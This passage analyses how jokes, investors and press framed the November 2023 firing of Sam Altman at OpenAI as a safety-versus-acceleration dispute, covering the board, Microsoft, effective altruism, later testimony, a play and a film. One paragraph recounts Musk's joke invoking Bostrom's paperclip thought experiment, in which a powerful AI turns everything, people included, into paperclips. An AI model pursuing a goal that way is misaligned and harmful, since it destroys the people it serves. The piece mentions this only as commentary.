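On Saturday 18 November, the day after the firing, Lichtenberg and Ivanova (2023) described what they called a leading early theory in *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman’s firing the biggest tech scandal*. According to this theory, idealistic nonprofit directors had removed Altman because he was straying from OpenAI's mission, and the dispute was part of a wider split between "accelerationists" and "doomers".

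Some reporting supported the theory. An anonymous source had told Bloomberg that Altman and the board clashed over the pace of development, how to commercialise products and how to reduce potential harms. Current and former employees had told a *New York Times* reporter that Altman and Brockman could be too aggressive about starting new products. But the directors had not confirmed any of this, and Lichtenberg and Ivanova presented the theory only as a possibility.

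It is hard to be that careful in a joke, because the audience has to accept the premise to find it funny. The people joking on X also needed characters, so they gave the board, Altman and Microsoft roles.

### The board as "decels"

The jokes cast the directors as the villains. One early joke, by the X user growing_daniel, used Yudkowsky, who opposed unrestrained AI development, to represent the tensions inside OpenAI.

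People on the e/acc side made the same point more aggressively. Andreessen posted "E/acc!" on Saturday afternoon. He also reposted a thread in which Matt Parlmer, the founder of a manufacturing company, told "doomer people" that they had used up their one shot on "this ridiculous stunt". An account called Beff Jezos replied that this had always been the plan: "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt." It advised readers to make sure their own boards were "e/acc-friendly rather than EA-inclined". *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) collected these posts and a more practical one by the venture capitalist David Sacks. Sacks wanted founders and investors with "skin in the game" to replace the directors, and an ordinary corporation to replace the nonprofit. Blaming the crisis on worries about safety made it easier to argue that investors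 should be in charge.

Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, also did not know the reason for the firing, but he made his criticism conditional. "If this is really some EA, decel, AI safety coup", he wrote, then the board had destroyed $80 billion of value and investors would sue.

Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, quoted Armstrong and joked that, for the second November in a row, a red-hot startup founded by a man named Sam had imploded. The first was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a famous effective altruist, who was awaiting sentence for defrauding his customers. Roberts admitted that the names were a coincidence and that nobody knew how much effective altruism had contributed to OpenAI's troubles. PYMNTS's *What Does it Mean to be Good for Humanity?* used the same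 coincidence to put the two men on opposite sides, with Bankman-Fried as effective altruism's Sam and Altman as e/acc's.

When the board hired Shear on Sunday night, people searched his old posts for evidence that he was a decel. They found one from September 2023 in which he wrote that if AI development was moving at a speed of ten, he would prefer one or two. DailyAI's *Harry Potter and the Effective Altruists running OpenAI* (2023) reported that he shared some of the directors' fears. The headline probably refers to Yudkowsky's long Harry Potter fan fiction, which is popular among people who worry about AI. But the label didn't fit Shear well, since he wrote in the post announcing his new job that he would not have accepted it without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models.

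### Altman as the returning founder

Late on Friday the investor Ron Conway compared the firing to Apple's board pushing out Steve Jobs in 1985. Ashlee Vance, a Bloomberg writer, thought OpenAI's decision was stranger, as if Apple had fired Jobs after the iPhone had become the best-selling computer in history. It was well known in the technology industry that Jobs came back in 1997 and Apple became enormously successful. So within hours of the firing, people could already see Altman as a founder who would return and make the board look foolish.

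Altman's case was less like Jobs's than it sounded. Apple's board sided against Jobs after two of his computers had sold badly, whereas Altman had just overseen one of the most successful product launches ever. Jobs was also away for twelve years, compared with five days for Altman.

The film and television jokes about Altman's return had the same plot, in which a fired boss walks back in. People had posted the *Entourage* and David Byrne clips over the weekend, and on 22 November, when he was actually returning, another user announced it with a scene from *The Office* (Daily Dot, 2023). Anyone could enjoy these jokes without having an opinion about AI or knowing much about it.

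Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, written on the Monday of the crisis, blamed the directors' silence for making Altman the "protagonist and hero". It said his posts on X made him look like a deposed elected official whose popularity was about to return him to power.

### Microsoft as the winner

After Nadella announced that he was hiring Altman, people joked that Microsoft had acquired OpenAI without paying for it. In one meme from *Sam Altman and OpenAI saga summed up in 5 memes* (Mukul, 2023), Nadella watches the board replace Altman with Murati and then steps in to settle everything.

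Musk joked that Altman and Brockman would now have to use Teams, Microsoft's unpopular software for meetings and messages. The board had fired Altman on Google Meet, a competing product. Musk also joked that Clippy, the cartoon paperclip that used to offer unwanted help in Microsoft Office, "might paperclip us all!" This linked Microsoft to AI catastrophe through a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which someone tells a very powerful AI to make as many paperclips as possible and it turns everything, including people, into paperclips.

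Morris (2023), in *Elon Musk is enjoying changing the subject to OpenAI’s implosion*, also quotes Musk's serious claim that Microsoft had taken "de facto control" of OpenAI some time ago. The crisis only partly supported that claim. Microsoft's job offers put a lot of pressure on the board, but its new AI team never absorbed OpenAI's staff, and Microsoft ended the month with a non-voting board observer.

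Bird's Stalin photographs were less flattering to the directors. Stalin disappears along with his companions, much as the directors who removed Altman, except D'Angelo, lost their own seats within the week. The joke is about people who start a purge and become its victims, not about safety or profit.

### "Consistent with the mission"

The most damaging line about the directors came from the staff letter. According to the text in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, the employees wrote that the directors had told senior managers that letting OpenAI be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission." The employees did not explain in the letter how the subject had come up.

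Toner gave her explanation to the *Wall Street Journal* on 7 December. She said a lawyer for OpenAI had tried to pressure her by arguing that the firing might bring down the company. The lawyer also told her, she said, that she would breach her fiduciary duty, her legal obligation as a director, if she did not resign immediately. She disagreed. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, reports that she defended the idea that even OpenAI's destruction might fit its mission.

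This was a reasonable point about the board's duties, since the directors were supposed to put the mission ahead of the company. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI even promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, cared about safety and was close to building AGI first.

But Toner argued that a collapse could be compatible with the mission, which is very different from wanting one. She also still had to show that this firing was worth the risk, and the board had given employees no information to help them judge whether it was.

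Both sides had reasons to repeat the line. To employees, it meant that the directors were willing to sacrifice their jobs and shares for an abstract principle. It also meant that their threat to quit might not work, because it depended on the board wanting to save the company. Toner's defenders thought she had simply described her job. One of them compared criticising her to telling a fire captain not to mention that trainee firefighters may someday have to enter a burning building.

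Sutskever testified in 2025 that, on the weekend of the firing, the directors discussed a proposal to merge OpenAI with Anthropic and put Anthropic's leaders in charge. He was very unhappy about it and remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive". The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles. The episode makes the employees' fears look less exaggerated, although a merger would not necessarily have ended OpenAI's work when it ended the company's independence.

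### Khosla's "religion"

Vinod Khosla, the first venture capitalist to invest in OpenAI, turned the jokes about effective altruism into an argument. In an opinion piece for The Information on 20 November, he wrote that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" and its misapplication could have delayed AI's benefits, such as free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. He also mocked "fancy titles", citing Toner's as his example, and argued that the benefits of good founders far outweigh the risks of bad ones.

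Khosla had money at stake, which the article disclosed. A bigger problem is that his argument assumes the directors acted out of fear of an AI catastrophe, which they had not said. He still held to it in December, when he told Fortune (2023) that misinformed directors had been "applying the wrong religion instead of making rational decisions". On the same day Hoffman, another early investor and a former director, called the firing "a failure of board governance", a criticism that could be correct whatever the directors believed about AI.

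The chief executive of Cohere, an OpenAI competitor, also criticised the "self righteousness" of the effective altruism movement in a letter to his staff on 22 November, according to Bloomberg's *AI Startup Cohere’s CEO Slams Effective Altruism in Wake of OpenAI Drama* (2023).

Two of the four directors who fired Altman did have strong ties to effective altruism. Shortly before the crisis, OpenAI had told a reporter that none of its directors were effective altruists, but The Daily Beast pointed out that McCauley was on the UK board of the Centre for Effective Altruism. She and Toner were also on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation with roots in the movement.

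Semafor added D'Angelo to the list. Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* found little evidence for this beyond his having worked with Moskovitz at Facebook and sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, Asana. A search of the movement's main online forum, reported in the article, found Toner's name 87 times, McCauley's 24 times and D'Angelo's not at all. Sutskever worried about superintelligent AI, as Alan Turing did, but that worry does not make someone an effective altruist. Toner and McCauley could not have fired Altman without the votes of D'Angelo and Sutskever, both of whom had co-founded companies worth billions of dollars.

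*Obsolete* also reversed the comparison with Bankman-Fried. In 2018, effective altruists at his trading firm, Alameda Research, tried to force him out because they thought he was dishonest and reckless, but they lacked the power to do it and resigned. He kept a seat on the board of an effective altruist charity until 2019. The movement had trusted him too much, whereas at OpenAI people connected with it voted against a founder they had stopped trusting. *Obsolete* still called the firing botched and suggested that effective altruists would benefit from more respect for experience.

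Toby Ord, one of the movement's founders, told DailyAI that the board had held the power "on paper", but that much of it seemed to lie with Altman, the employees and Microsoft. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has given millions to related causes, told Semafor that the world should not rely on voluntary arrangements like OpenAI's.

At the end of November, the blogger Scott Alexander defended the movement more broadly in *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, an essay about the good it had done. When Pablo (2023) shared the essay on the movement's forum, one commenter agreed that effective altruists had done some really good things but did not think the essay had shown that their overall effect was positive. The commenter argued that most committed members probably cared most about preventing global catastrophes, so a list of other achievements could not settle the question.

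Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* rejected the choice between effective altruism and e/acc, describing both as a thin philosophical veneer over Silicon Valley's usual impulses.

### The denials

People involved in the crisis denied the safety explanation almost from the start. In his Saturday memo, Lightcap ruled out safety along with nearly every other explanation. On Sunday night Shear posted that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasons were completely different. After leaving the board, Toner wrote on X that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work", and she told the *Wall Street Journal* that the problem was trust.

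Each of these statements has a weakness. Lightcap had not been part of the decision. Shear had just arrived and was still asking the board for evidence, and his word "specific" left room for a more general disagreement. Toner had an obvious interest in not looking like a fanatic. But Lightcap wanted Altman back and Toner had voted to remove him, so their agreement on this point is significant. The testimony of 2025 and 2026, mostly about Altman's honesty, also supports them.

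Some evidence did support the story of safety against profit. Some employees had taken Sutskever's talk of protecting the mission as a complaint that OpenAI was moving too fast. *Platformer* wrote that Altman was trying to raise billions of dollars for a separate company to make AI chips, and that OpenAI's recent launch of custom chatbots had reportedly infuriated Sutskever. A dispute about honesty could easily have involved disagreements about products as well.

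The denials did not stop the safety story, probably because they offered no other explanation. Shear wrote that the reasons were different but did not say what they were. A reader who wanted to know why Altman had been fired could choose between "a breakdown in communication" and a battle over the future of humanity, and the second was much more interesting. By 24 November, one caption in Mukul's collection stated as fact that the board had lost confidence in Altman after disagreements about how fast to develop and monetise AI.

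Theories that blamed one person were no more accurate. Some people suspected D'Angelo because his company, Quora, ran a chatbot app called Poe, which OpenAI's custom chatbots might compete with. This reversed the usual story by giving a director the profit motive. D'Angelo did vote for the firing, but later evidence points to Sutskever and Murati as the main sources of the case against Altman. D'Angelo was also the only one of the four directors who voted for the firing to keep his seat, which would be unlikely if he had led it. Moskovitz fitted the story about effective altruism better because he funded so much of the movement, but he was not on the board and had no known role in the firing.

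### How far the jokes travelled

The like counts in Know Your Meme's entry are modest. A joke by the X user roon about OpenAI's internal structure drew more than 2,000 likes in under a day, and only the early joke about the general confusion has a higher count. The entry gives no figures for the Yudkowsky or Nadella jokes. A handful of examples picked by the site's contributors cannot show how many people on X believed the safety story, or whether a joke persuaded any of them.

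The story probably came less from the jokes than from a few people with large audiences, such as Andreessen, Armstrong and Musk, and the journalists who quoted them. Someone who never opened X could read about a "decel" coup in a business magazine on Monday morning.

Even so, most people were not following the story. When Musk's lawsuit went to trial in 2026, the jury pool came from the San Francisco Bay Area, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Fortune reported that Musk was well known among the potential jurors but that fewer knew who Altman was, even if they were familiar with ChatGPT.

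### The play and the film

Writers have since cast different people in these roles. Matthew Gasda's play *Doomers*, staged in a small Manhattan art gallery in early 2025, is set at a company called MindMesh in the hours after its board fires its leader, Seth. In the first act, Seth's colleagues argue about what to do next, and he complains, "I was fired for creating miracles." The second act is about the board. Characters based on Toner and D'Angelo appear alongside a jaded venture capitalist, a 25-year-old founder on magic mushrooms, and a version of Yudkowsky, who had earlier featured in a joke on X.

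The playwright Gasda told Kulp (2025), in *Sam Altman’s brief firing from OpenAI was so dramatic*, that many of the real directors were "quite opaque", so he felt free to add characters. The board's silence had given people on X the same freedom to invent. According to Kulp, Gasda portrays the board as neither especially noble nor especially rogue, and most of his characters are ambitious, self-interested and often bumbling.

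Luca Guadagnino's film *Artificial* sides with Sutskever against Altman. The A.V. Club's *Artificial doesn’t pull punches in its scathingly comic look at OpenAI’s origins* (2026) describes Andrew Garfield's Altman as a manipulative Bond villain who puts speed ahead of safety. Yura Borisov plays Sutskever as an awkward, innocent genius who has to stand up to his loudest supporter. World of Reel compared this Sutskever to Eduardo Saverin, the betrayed co-founder in *The Social Network*, whom Garfield played in 2010.

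The film's history resembles one of the jokes about big technology companies. Amazon MGM Studios had approved the film but dropped it in June 2026, several months after Amazon completed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI, according to Screen Daily. The timing looks suspicious, but it does not prove that the studio dropped the film because of the investment. The distributor Neon bought the film, which premiered at the New York Film Festival on 5 October. Dark Horizons' *First Trailer* (2026) reports that reshoots made it "markedly darker" than the original script, and that it will open in a limited number of US cinemas on 25 December and more widely in January.

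*Artificial* reverses the roles of November 2023, when Altman was the hero and the people who fired him were the villains, but it still sets safety against speed and money. Its Sutskever is too earnest to lie, even when the company's future depends on it. The real Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year and sent the board his case in a disappearing email.
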